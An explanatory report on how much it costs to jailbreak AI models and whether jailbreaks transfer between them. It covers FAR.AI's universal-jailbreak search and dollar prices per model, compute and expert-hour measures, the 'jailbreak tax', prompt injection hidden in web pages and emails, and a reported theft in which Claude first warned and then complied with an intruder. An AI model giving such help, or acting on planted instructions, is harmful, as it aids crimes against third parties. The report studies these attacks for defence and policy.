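# Attack and Defence Costs When Attacks Can Be Tailored to Each AI Model, and Whether Model Diversity Raises or Lowers Misuse Risk

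## Attackers, safeguards and the choice between many models and one

Companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, try to keep people from using the models to commit crimes or prepare attacks, and some people try to get round these protections. How much money, time and skill each side uses depends partly on how many models there are. An attack that works on one company's model may fail on another's, and the attacker then has to tailor it, which means adapting it to that particular model and its protections.

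Twenty different models can be safer or less safe than one, depending on what the attacker wants to do and on a few costs and probabilities that researchers have only recently begun to measure.

### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A safeguard is any measure a provider uses to stop a model from giving harmful help. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, distinguish measures built into the model from measures placed around it. To build safeguards into the model, developers can remove dangerous material from its training text, reward it in training for harmless answers, and train it to withstand known attacks. Around the finished model, providers can filter inputs and outputs, monitor users, and cut off those who show signs of malicious intent. All of these measures have drawbacks. For example, filters need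 extra computing power, and strict account rules can lock out researchers who are testing the model for good reasons.

A layered defence puts several safeguards on one model, so an attacker has to get past all of them. The layers help most when they fail in different ways. If the same trick defeats both the refusal training and the filter, the two together give little more protection than one.

A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Bengio and colleagues mention a crowd-sourcing project that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers train against the attacks they know about, and attackers look for new ones. A single lucky answer is of little use to someone with a long project, so FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests safeguards, looks for universal jailbreaks. Its *Introducing the AI Security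 Leaderboard* (2026) defines these as reusable jailbreaks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

Several safeguards operated during a theft of Mexican government data but did not prevent it. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), an unknown intruder spent about a month, starting in December 2025, using Anthropic's model Claude against Mexican agencies. Gambit, the security company that uncovered the case, said the intruder took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent and later complied, though it still refused some requests. When Claude ran into difficulties, the intruder turned to OpenAI's ChatGPT. Gambit's researchers say ChatGPT supplied further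 guidance, but OpenAI says its tools refused. Both companies banned the accounts, which makes another attempt harder but does not recover the stolen data.

### Hosted and open-weight models

Claude and ChatGPT are hosted models, meaning they run on computers that the provider controls. Users reach them through a website, an app or a programming interface. The provider can inspect every request, close an account, and fix a weakness for all users at once.

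An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), anyone can download. Users can run it privately and change it. Bengio and colleagues describe people retraining such models on harmful examples, undoing earlier safety training, or deleting the code that blocks harmful uses. The developer has no account to ban and cannot recall the copies. A download site can remove a model, which stops many casual users, but a determined user will find a copy elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats release as irreversible and the safeguards as relatively easy to remove.

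The protection most likely to survive after a model is downloaded is that it never learned the harmful material. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples from the training data can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though the model may also lose some useful knowledge.

An open-weight model limits how much it makes sense for an attacker to spend on breaking a hosted one, but only for jobs that the open-weight model can do. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so the attackers with most reason to pay for a jailbreak are those who need the newest capabilities. Open-weight models can also help with jailbreaking, since attackers may be able to study them at leisure for weaknesses that similar hosted models share.

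### Why security is partly a matter of economics

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause insecurity at least as much as the technical flaws that engineers had long tried to fix with better cryptography and firewalls. His opening example was disputed cash machine withdrawals. American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security, because they spent the money more effectively.

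Anderson drew a general rule from this, that trouble is likely wherever the party able to protect a system is not the party that suffers when protection fails. He borrowed another example from the economist Hal Varian, in which a computer owner might pay $100 for antivirus software to protect the machine but would hardly pay $1 to stop criminals from using it to attack Amazon. The Mexican theft fits the rule fairly well. Anthropic and OpenAI could have strengthened the safeguards, but most of the people whose tax records leaked were not customers of either company. A provider has other reasons to care, including its reputation and the law, but these may not reflect the full harm.

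The economic approach grew into a field of its own. Anderson and Varian's circle held the first workshop on the economics of information security in June 2002, and research has since spread to the measurement of online crime and the psychology of security, as Anderson recounts in *Security Economics*.

Anderson's 2001 paper also includes a calculation about attack and defence. Suppose a large program has a million bugs, and a tester needs a billion hours on average to find any particular one. An attacker with 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug a year. A defender with ten million hours finds about 10,000, but has only about a 1 percent chance of having found the attacker's bug. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, but his own assumptions yield the lower figures, which make his case stronger.) The attacker has the advantage because he needs only one hole and can choose where to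 look for it, while the defender has to guard everywhere.

Many technically possible attacks never happen because they would lose money, which helps explain why everybody isn't hacked every day. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research pointed out that two billion internet users cannot each face a determined personal enemy, because there are far too few attackers. Criminals who work for money have to earn more than they spend, including what they spend on finding suitable victims and turning stolen access into cash. Herley cited a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

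Anderson and Herley describe different kinds of attacker. Anderson imagined a member of the Irish Republican Army who wants one list of informers from one army computer, is not seeking profit, and nearly always gets in. Herley wrote about businesses that need a large supply of victims and often decide that an attack is not worthwhile. Herley's profit test therefore applies poorly to a terrorist or an intelligence service, although even they have limited budgets and some choice of methods. AI misuse involves both kinds of attacker, and the number of models affects them differently.

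### When one model is enough, and when every model counts

In any-one misuse, the attacker uses the AI model as a tool and needs only one that is capable enough. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) documents a case from October 2025, when a ChatGPT user whom the company links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

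The user's other reports described a much larger operation that ran DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese families of open-weight models, on its own machines. That does not prove that either was used to plan the Takaichi campaign, since any of the operation's hundreds of employees could have written the plan. The campaign also achieved little. The most popular image that OpenAI found on one art-sharing site had 108 views. Still, the refusal does not seem to have stopped the operators. It seems only to have changed which tool they used, or whether they used one at all.

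OpenAI notes that malicious users may use different models at different stages of their work, as the intruder in Mexico tried to do. An attacker may therefore need more than one model to carry out a whole crime, but for each stage still needs only one that will help.

In a many-target attack, the victims are users of AI systems, and each additional system the attacker breaks adds to the gain. The Mexican agencies were victims too, but not as users of an AI system, so that theft was any-one misuse. A clear many-target case involves AI agents, which are systems that browse the web, make purchases or carry out other tasks for their users. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate visiting agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In this technique, called prompt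 injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system will read. If the text works on five brands of agent rather than one, the attacker can rob the users of all five, and the website costs no more to run. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes similar attacks by email, found by the security company Barracuda, that are meant to manipulate both the human recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

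One planted text can affect products from different companies. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave Claude and OpenAI's Codex an algebra quiz with five visible problems and a sixth that was invisible on the page but present in the text that software extracts from the file. Both assistants solved the sixth problem, which shows that using two brands does not guarantee two separate defences. The test covered only two systems and the hidden request was harmless, so we can infer little from it about how often a demand for money would succeed.

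Variety in locks can help or hinder a burglar, depending on the goal. Five doors with different locks help a burglar who wants to get into one particular house, since one of the locks may be weak, but a burglar who wants to rob five houses would much prefer that they all had the same lock.

The same reasoning applies to models. In any-one misuse, each additional model with different weaknesses gives the attacker another option. The attacker can try them all and use whichever takes the least effort, so excellent safeguards on nineteen models do not help much if the twentieth is capable and badly protected. In a layered defence, by contrast, the attacker has to get past every barrier. In a many-target attack, differences between models hinder the attacker, because an attack that works on one system has to be reworked for the next, and each version works on only part of the population. Herley's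 example from ordinary software is a technique that varies the layout of a program's memory from one computer to another. Without it, attacking a million machines can take hardly more effort than attacking one, but with it the attack needs fresh effort each time.

An attacker who needs to break only one model gains nothing from an extra model that is too weak for the job or that resists exactly the attacks the existing models resist. Variety among targets does little to deter an attacker who can rework an attack for each target with almost no effort. It is also better at preventing all the targets from being compromised at once than at preventing any compromise at all.

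Model diversity means having several models whose safeguards fail in different ways. In a monoculture, most users depend on the same system or on systems with the same flaws, so a dozen products built on one underlying model may still form a monoculture. Security researchers argued at length about monoculture in ordinary software well before language models arrived.

### What an analyst has to estimate

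An analyst needs six estimates to determine which effect is larger in a given case. Let *n* be the number of models that the attacker can access and that are capable enough for the task.

1. The price to break one model is the expected spending needed to find one working, reusable jailbreak for it. Among the four leading models that FAR.AI tested in July 2026, it ran from $58 to more than $14,000.

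2. Transfer is the success of an attack developed on one model when somebody uses it unchanged on another. It is one sign of correlated failure, the tendency of several models to fail to the same attack. The letter *r* stands for the share of outcomes that the models have in common. At *r* = 0, the result on one model gives no clue to the result on the next; at *r* = 1, they all fall or all hold.

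3. The cost of tailoring has two parts. The set-up cost *F* is what the attacker spends once, whatever the number of models attacked. The per-model cost *a* is what the attacker spends again for each further model. Since the money may be wasted, the analyst also needs *p*, the chance that a tailored attempt on a given model succeeds.

4. The attacker's choice determines which of these costs anyone actually pays. A refused attacker may persist, give up, do the work by hand, or move to a less protected model. That last move is called displacement, and where it is easy, a price measured on the best-defended model overstates what misuse costs.

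5. The defender's costs include building and running the safeguards, and also the honest customers whom they turn away.

6. The defender's incentives decide how much of that bill a provider is willing to pay. They also affect how well it spends the money: the American banks in Anderson's comparison had the smaller security budgets and the smaller fraud problem.

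## Estimating what it costs to break one model

Researchers have measured the resources needed to break a model in dollars, computation and hours of expert work. An attacker with a budget cares most about dollars, but a dollar figure depends heavily on which costs the testers counted. Measuring computation lets researchers compare very different kinds of attack on one scale. Hours are the crudest unit because people differ so much in skill, but they come from the tests that most resemble what a determined attacker would do.

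### FAR.AI's test of four models

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI arrived at its dollar figures. In June and July 2026, FAR.AI's testers attacked four flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

The testers collected 67 jailbreak techniques from papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers, and added a few of their own. They adapted most of the techniques, because providers tend to block the exact wording of prompts that have circulated. The techniques can be combined into more than 100 million candidate jailbreaks, so the testers worked with two samples. A program drew 1,000 candidates at random. One experienced red-teamer, a specialist who attacks systems to find their weaknesses, built another 500 from techniques that tend to work in practice.

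They tried these candidates on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical questions with little or no innocent use, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half openly state a harmful aim. Without a jailbreak, the models refused almost every request. With ten tries per request, Grok answered 15 of the 360, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol one each, and Claude none.

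Running every candidate on every request would have taken more than two million queries, so the testers filtered candidates in three stages, separately for each model and domain. They first tried each candidate on eight requests per domain and kept those that worked on at least four. They then tried the remaining candidates on 24 new requests and kept those that worked on at least half. Finally, they ran the rest on all 72 requests in the domain and counted a candidate as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 percent. Three automated graders scored each answer for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and an answer counted as a success only if it satisfied all three.

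Of the 1,000 random candidates, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok in at least one domain, and 18 were for Gemini. The red-teamer's 500 candidates succeeded far more often, with 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. None of the 1,500 was a universal jailbreak for Claude or GPT-5.6 Sol in any domain.

In biology, no candidate reached the bar on any of the four models, probably because the providers filter biology requests heavily. All four systems blocked at least 80 percent of the plain biology requests before the model began to answer, while Grok's and Gemini's filters let every plain cyber request through. Filters can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol's filters let almost all the chemical requests through and still no chemical jailbreak worked reliably.

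### From jailbreaks to dollars

FAR.AI publishes two prices for each of the weaker models, and they differ a good deal.

The simpler estimate is an average. Timm and colleagues divide what they spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it produced, which gives $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Multiplying these averages by the number of jailbreaks gives a total search cost of roughly $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. For Grok in the cyber domain alone, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports an average of $24. The average for a single domain can be lower than the overall average because a jailbreak that works in several domains counts in each of them but only once overall.

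A real attacker has no use for 63 jailbreaks at a bulk price. One is enough. And if many of the 63 are small variations on one idea, the count exaggerates how many separate weaknesses the model has. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost for an attacker who works through the candidates one at a time and stops at the first that proves reliable:

*expected cost = price per attempt × samples per candidate × candidates tried × duplication factor*

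The price per attempt is what the provider charges for the input and output text. The number of attempts depends on how the attacker tests. Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who tries each candidate jailbreak on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the rest on up to 103. They chose 103 because a test of that size has an 80 percent chance of recognising a jailbreak that works 85 percent of the time and a 5 percent risk of accepting one that works 75 percent of the time. The first eight attempts count towards the 103, so a candidate that passes the first test needs up to 95 more.

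The number of candidates the attacker has to try depends on how many would pass both tests. Borderline candidates affect this number less than they affect the average price, because by the formula, a candidate that scored exactly 75 percent has only slightly more than a one-in-three chance of passing the longer test.

The duplication factor corrects for near-copies among the working candidates. It is 1 if they share only the techniques that every candidate uses, and it rises as they share more. Ten identical jailbreaks would give a factor of 10, so they would count as one.

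Suppose that each sample costs $0.02 and that 5 percent of candidates survive the first eight samples and go on to another 95. An average candidate then takes 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 samples and costs $0.255. If one candidate in 50 works, the attacker expects to spend $12.75 to find the first. A duplication factor of 2 doubles that to $25.50. Without the quick first test, every candidate would need all 103 samples, and the expected cost, including duplication, would be $206.

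For the real models, Timm and colleagues arrive at these sequential prices:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

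The quick first test matters as much here as in the small example. Without it, a chemical jailbreak of Grok would cost $719 instead of $102, and a cyber jailbreak of Gemini would cost about $6,200 instead of $581. The cost also rises roughly in proportion to the length of the second test, which depends on how sure the attacker wants to be. Timm and colleagues varied these settings widely and the order of the models never changed, so the ranking is much more reliable than the dollar amounts.

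The duplication factor is the weakest part of the formula. If an attacker draws candidates at random, the average number of draws needed to get the first hit depends on how many candidates work, not on how similar they are. Suppose half of 1,000 candidates work and any two of these overlap by a fifth. The attacker needs two draws on average, but the formula gives about 200. The factor makes more sense as an allowance for cases where the attacker's collection lacks the one good idea or the provider has just blocked it. For someone with FAR.AI's toolkit, a cyber jailbreak of Grok probably costs between the $24 average and the $206 in the table.

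The entries of over $14,200 are lower bounds. A search that finds nothing gives no average cost, so Timm and colleagues rely on a statistical rule. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, one can be 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below about three in 1,000. They use the highest plausible success rate to calculate the least an attacker would have to spend, assuming the pool contains a universal jailbreak. The true price could be many times higher, or this kind of search might never succeed. The bound is the same for Claude, for GPT-5.6 Sol and for biology on the two weaker models, so it can't be used to rank them. It mostly reflects how long FAR.AI searched, since twice as many failures would have roughly doubled it.

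Providers replace their models every few months, and a successor isn't always harder to break. All ten biology jailbreaks that the red-teamer had found in Grok 4.3 failed on Grok 4.5, yet the random search found more jailbreaks in the new version than in the old. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of its own tests, covers models from late 2026 but reports success rates, not prices. In its chemical weapons tests, a single attempt broke Google's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need on average about 18 tries for one success with the first model and 71 with the second. One success is much less than a reusable jailbreak, so breaking either model presumably costs a good deal more than those tries.

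### Computation

Security engineers describe the strength of a computer system by its work factor, the amount of computation an attacker needs to break it. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language models in *Risk Under Pressure*. They object that the usual measure, the share of attacks that succeed within a fixed number of tries, counts every try equally, however much computation it takes. It also gives a score of 100 percent both to a model that complies on the first try and to one that complies only on the tenth.

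The unit of measurement is the floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step. The total includes the operations used by the attack, the target model and the program that judges the answers. A risk-compute curve then shows what share of harmful requests the attack has got through at each level of computation. The amount of computation at which the curve reaches 50 percent is the estimate of what it takes to break the model.

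Ehghaghi and colleagues ran three attacks on small open-weight models with up to about eight billion parameters, allowing at most ten tries per request. The first attack picks from a set of fixed templates. In the second, another language model rewrites the request after each refusal. The third uses the target's internal calculations, so the attacker needs the weights. On the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the templates reached a 50 percent success rate after 23 trillion operations, the rewriting after 39 trillion and the weight-based attack after 400 trillion. After ten tries, the templates had succeeded on 94 percent of requests and the rewriting on 97 percent. Comparing only those final success rates would miss that the rewriting took 70 percent more computation than the templates to reach 50 percent.

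Larger models were better protected mainly against the weight-based attack, which takes more compute than the template attack. Going from half a billion to seven billion parameters multiplied the compute needed for the weight-based attack by 20, but for the template attack by only 2.8, and a sensible attacker would use the templates. Further training sometimes made a model easier to break. The developers of Tulu 3, an open model, released a copy from each stage of training. The template attack needed 52 trillion operations after the first round of instruction training, 41 trillion after the second and 26 trillion after the third. The compute needed to break a single model also varied up to about fivefold between categories of harm.

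This much computation costs very little money. Running the template attack on 200 requests took half an hour to an hour on a single graphics processor, or 9 to 18 seconds per request. Computation is therefore a good measure for comparing attacks but of little use for judging whether an attacker can afford them. It also suits open-weight models better than hosted ones, because outsiders seldom know a hosted model's size and pay by the amount of text.

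### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Davies (2025) compared two models released six months apart. AISI's team broke the first in about ten minutes and the second in more than seven hours. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the change as a 40-fold increase in the time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse, and adds that the team has found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

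Part of the increase may be because the team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew, so the ten minutes included almost no searching.

The times varied nearly as much in other comparisons. One model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different providers, some took half an hour and others five hours. Davies calls time a rough metric, but the pattern agrees with FAR.AI's table. An analyst needs a separate cost estimate for each model and kind of harm, because a single estimate per model would be badly wrong for some uses.

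Davies found that capability scores, which are widely published, only weakly predict how hard a model is to break. In data from an attack competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, scores on a difficult science test explained about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). He credits the large improvements in robustness to deliberate investment by companies, for example in separate programs that flag harmful conversations.

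The figures from 2026 are of the same order. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks for the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch, some within hours.

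FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in either GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. At an assumed wage of $200 an hour, six hours of expert work costs $1,200, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's lower bound. The two organisations may have attacked slightly different safeguards, since OpenAI made changes after AISI's reports and AISI couldn't verify how well the final version of GPT-5.5 held up. A more important reason for the difference is probably that a human expert learns from each refusal and changes the attack, while FAR.AI fixed its candidate attacks in advance.

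Experts also get better with practice. Davies has found that his team comes up with more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. If two models a year apart both take experts six hours to break, the second may well be much harder for anyone who hasn't improved in the meantime.

### Costs and attacks that the estimates leave out

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to what the target does, because each one needs an expensive search against the live model. This omission matters most for the best-defended models. AI4I's *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and an older Claude model with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises almost never worked, which fits FAR.AI's result, and most of the successful attacks were adaptive. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite earlier research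 in which adaptive attacks beat 12 published defences more than 90 percent of the time, although the defences' original tests had shown failure rates near zero.

The omission hardly matters for Grok or Gemini, since an attacker who can break either model for a few hundred dollars with fixed attacks doesn't need anything cleverer. It matters more for Claude or GPT-5.6 Sol, because the $14,200 bound applies to only one method of attack, which a serious attacker might never use.

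The dollar prices also leave out labour and tools, because Timm and colleagues count only what the provider charges. To use their method, an attacker would also need the collection of techniques, the software that combines them, a set of test requests and a reliable way to recognise success. Most of that preparation belongs in the set-up cost *F*, while the provider's charges belong in the per-model cost *a*. FAR.AI warns that its figures are not market prices.

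Skill can replace much of the searching. For Grok, 77 percent of the red-teamer's candidates were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6 percent of the random ones. Someone with that experience would usually need to test only one or two candidates, which would cost very little. Someone without it has to acquire it, hire a person who has it, or pay for the longer search.

The formula also leaves out the risk of getting caught. In the small example above, the attacker sends about 1,275 harmful requests for $25.50. A provider that monitors its users might well close the account before the search is over, and the attacker would then have to pay for new accounts and work harder to hide. This could easily cost more than the requests.

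Grading errors, by contrast, make the models look safer than they are. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand and found that the automated graders had missed 23.6 percent of successes but had counted only 2.3 percent of failures as successes. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak would have to work about 98 percent of the time to reach the 75 percent needed to pass. In biology the graders missed a third of successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score only about 67 percent and fail.

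The misses cannot be spread that evenly, because ten biology jailbreaks did meet the threshold on Grok 4.3. Still, the absence of successful biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini is less reassuring than it looks. The problem seems smaller for the stronger companies. The hand-checked answers included 200 from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second review the checkers found no real successes among them.

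### Whether a jailbroken model is still useful

FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and to the point, but not whether the procedures would work, so a wrong answer could still satisfy the graders. If jailbreaking makes a model much less competent, the attacker has paid for bad advice and may not find out until the experiment fails.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure this without asking anyone to grade bomb recipes. They made models refuse questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, then jailbroke the models and marked the results. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

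*jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ original accuracy*

If a jailbreak lowers a model's accuracy from 80 percent to 60 percent, the jailbreak tax is 25 percent. The tax counts only questions the model answers, so refusals don't affect it. Of the eight jailbreaks that Nikolić and colleagues tested, some barely reduced accuracy, while one cut accuracy in mathematics by up to 92 percent. Jailbreaks that heavily reworded the request tended to reduce accuracy the most, and more capable models did not have a lower tax.

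That last finding has not held up with newer models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using multiple-choice questions in biology and other sciences. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable, lost 33.1 percent of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7 percent. Many of the jailbreaks encode the request, and the weaker models often failed because they couldn't decode it. The most effective attack, an automated adaptive one, got past Anthropic's filters on 92 to 100 percent of 25 test requests and reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5 percent.

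Some of the difference between the two studies comes from method. Zhu and colleagues asked each question in ten ways and kept the best score for each jailbreak, as a patient attacker might, which lowers the measured tax. But they used the same procedure for all five models, so it doesn't explain why the tax fell so steeply from the weakest to the strongest. All four authors work at Anthropic, which could have defended its models more easily if the tax had stayed high. They advise developers not to rely on the tax when arguing that a model is safe.

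Long tasks may be an exception. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced performance nearly twice as much on the test that demands the most reasoning as on the one that relies mainly on recall (21.8 against 12.0 percent, averaged over all the models). In a preliminary trial on a many-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost 40 percent of its performance. Small losses at each step can add up in this way. A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right 95 percent of the time finishes the whole task without a mistake in 60 percent of cases. If its accuracy at each step falls by 7.7 percent, that drops to 27 percent.

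AISI's results with GPT-5.6 suggest otherwise. Its jailbreaks held up through long hacking tasks, according to Penligent, and the model seemed to perform as well as before on public tests of attack skills. A cyberattacker can also see immediately whether code runs and ask for a correction, which someone following a laboratory procedure often can't do. For short factual help from a leading model, an analyst should assume the tax is close to zero. For a long project it might be anywhere from zero to 40 percent, so it is safer not to subtract it from the estimated risk until someone has measured it on that kind of work.

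## Estimating how far an attack on one model works on others

If a jailbreak that an attacker has paid for on Grok also works on Gemini, breaking Gemini costs only the few requests needed to try it. FAR.AI estimated the cost of breaking each model separately, so its figures don't show how often a jailbreak of one model works on another.

To measure transfer, researchers develop an attack on one model (the source), run it unchanged on another (the target) and compare the success rates. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research with experiments of its own, define the transfer rate as the share of prompts that succeed on the target. They also define a ratio:

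*transfer ratio = success rate on the target ÷ success rate on the source*

An attack that succeeds 60 percent of the time on the source and 30 percent on the target has a ratio of 0.5. The ratio can also exceed 1, and one of the 13 methods that Xu and colleagues tested averaged 2.62. They counted every prompt the method had written for the source, including those that failed there, and some of the failures worked on weaker targets. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, call a jailbreak transferable only if it works on both models. An analyst needs to know which prompts each study counted before comparing their transfer rates.

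### From image classifiers to language models

In 2013 and 2014, researchers found that changes too small for people to notice in a picture can make an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, give the wrong label. They also found that other classifiers often mislabel the same altered picture, an effect called transfer. An attacker can therefore succeed without knowing the target's design, parameters or training data, as *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) explains.

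However, attacks did not always transfer. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports an experiment in which attacks transferred between two simple classifiers of handwritten digits more than 60 percent of the time. In another experiment, on specially constructed data, both classifiers were still easy to fool, but fooling each one required a different change. Two models can be equally easy to fool without sharing a weakness, so *r* has to be measured separately from *p*.

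*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) showed that attacks developed on two open-weight chatbots, Vicuna and Guanaco, also worked on hosted ones. Cai and colleagues put the success rates at over 85 percent on GPT-3.5 and over 45 percent on GPT-4 and Claude 1. Claude 2 was more resistant.

Later results were mixed. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that two teams independently tried and failed to transfer jailbreaks hidden in images between models that can read pictures. Xu and colleagues ran an automated attack of the same broad type as the 2023 one against ten models. It succeeded on 91 to 99 percent of requests on six of them and on 0 to 5 percent on the other four, all hosted models, so the average across all ten is far from the rate for any one model.

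### Similar models and similar weaknesses

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), later renamed *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell, Brinkmann and He looked for a way to predict transfer. They used 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, which make 380 ordered source-target pairs. Every model answered each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts ten times, and an automated judge scored how helpful and harmful the answers were.

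Angell and colleagues measure the similarity of two models using only harmless prompts. A language model represents each prompt internally as a long list of numbers, and prompts that the model treats alike end up close together. For each of 10,000 prompts, the researchers found the 100 nearest neighbours in each model. The similarity is the number of neighbour links the two models share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If the models agree on 50 of every 100 neighbours, the similarity is 50 ÷ 150, or about 0.33.

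A jailbreak's strength on one model was always a good predictor of its success on another when the two models were very similar, but only sometimes when they were dissimilar. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. High similarity is therefore a reason to expect shared weaknesses, though dissimilar models may share them too.

Gupta and colleagues seem at first to contradict this, because they found a whole class of attacks that hardly transfers at all. These attacks change the numbers inside a model instead of the text it reads. Imagine two networks that give identical answers to every input, but the second stores its representations in a rotated form. Any text that fools the first must fool the second. A change to the first network's internal numbers, however, points in what is effectively a random direction in the second. Its average effect there is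 zero, and its typical size, as a fraction of the original effect, is

*√(2 ÷ πH)*

where *H* is the number of dimensions in the representation. With 4,096 dimensions that is about 1.2 percent.

The experimental results were consistent with the theory. Internal attacks that broke one language model mostly had no effect on others with the same number of dimensions. Text attacks developed on pairs of picture-reading models had success rates from 0 to 100 percent on 14 others, and tended to succeed more often on those with the same underlying language model.

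The two papers are compatible, since internal attacks did transfer between models whose representations were closely aligned. An analyst can usually ignore internal attacks because they require access to the model's weights, and anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards directly.

### Transfer between leading models

The best evidence on leading models comes from prompt injection attacks on AI agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 and on two more. How well an attack transferred depended heavily on where it came from:

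| Model the attack had broken | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | (source) | 44–81% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that beat the strongest model usually worked on weaker ones, but attacks that beat a weak model rarely worked on the strongest. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack must exploit something basic in how models follow instructions to get past strong safety training.

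The competition itself may explain part of the pattern, because participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on the next. Some of the attacks recorded against Opus had probably beaten other models first, and there were only 44 of them. But many attacks failed even when the organisers repeated them on the model they had already broken. Repeats on the Claude and GPT models worked about half the time or somewhat more, so a transfer rate of 44 percent is high by comparison.

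An earlier competition showed the same asymmetry. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers 4,700 selected attacks on 19 models. It also reports that models from the same provider tend to have similar weaknesses. One reusable attack succeeded in 45 to 58 percent of the test scenarios on three Gemini models, and in 33 percent on a Cohere model and a Meta model. The paper warns of correlated failures across AI systems.

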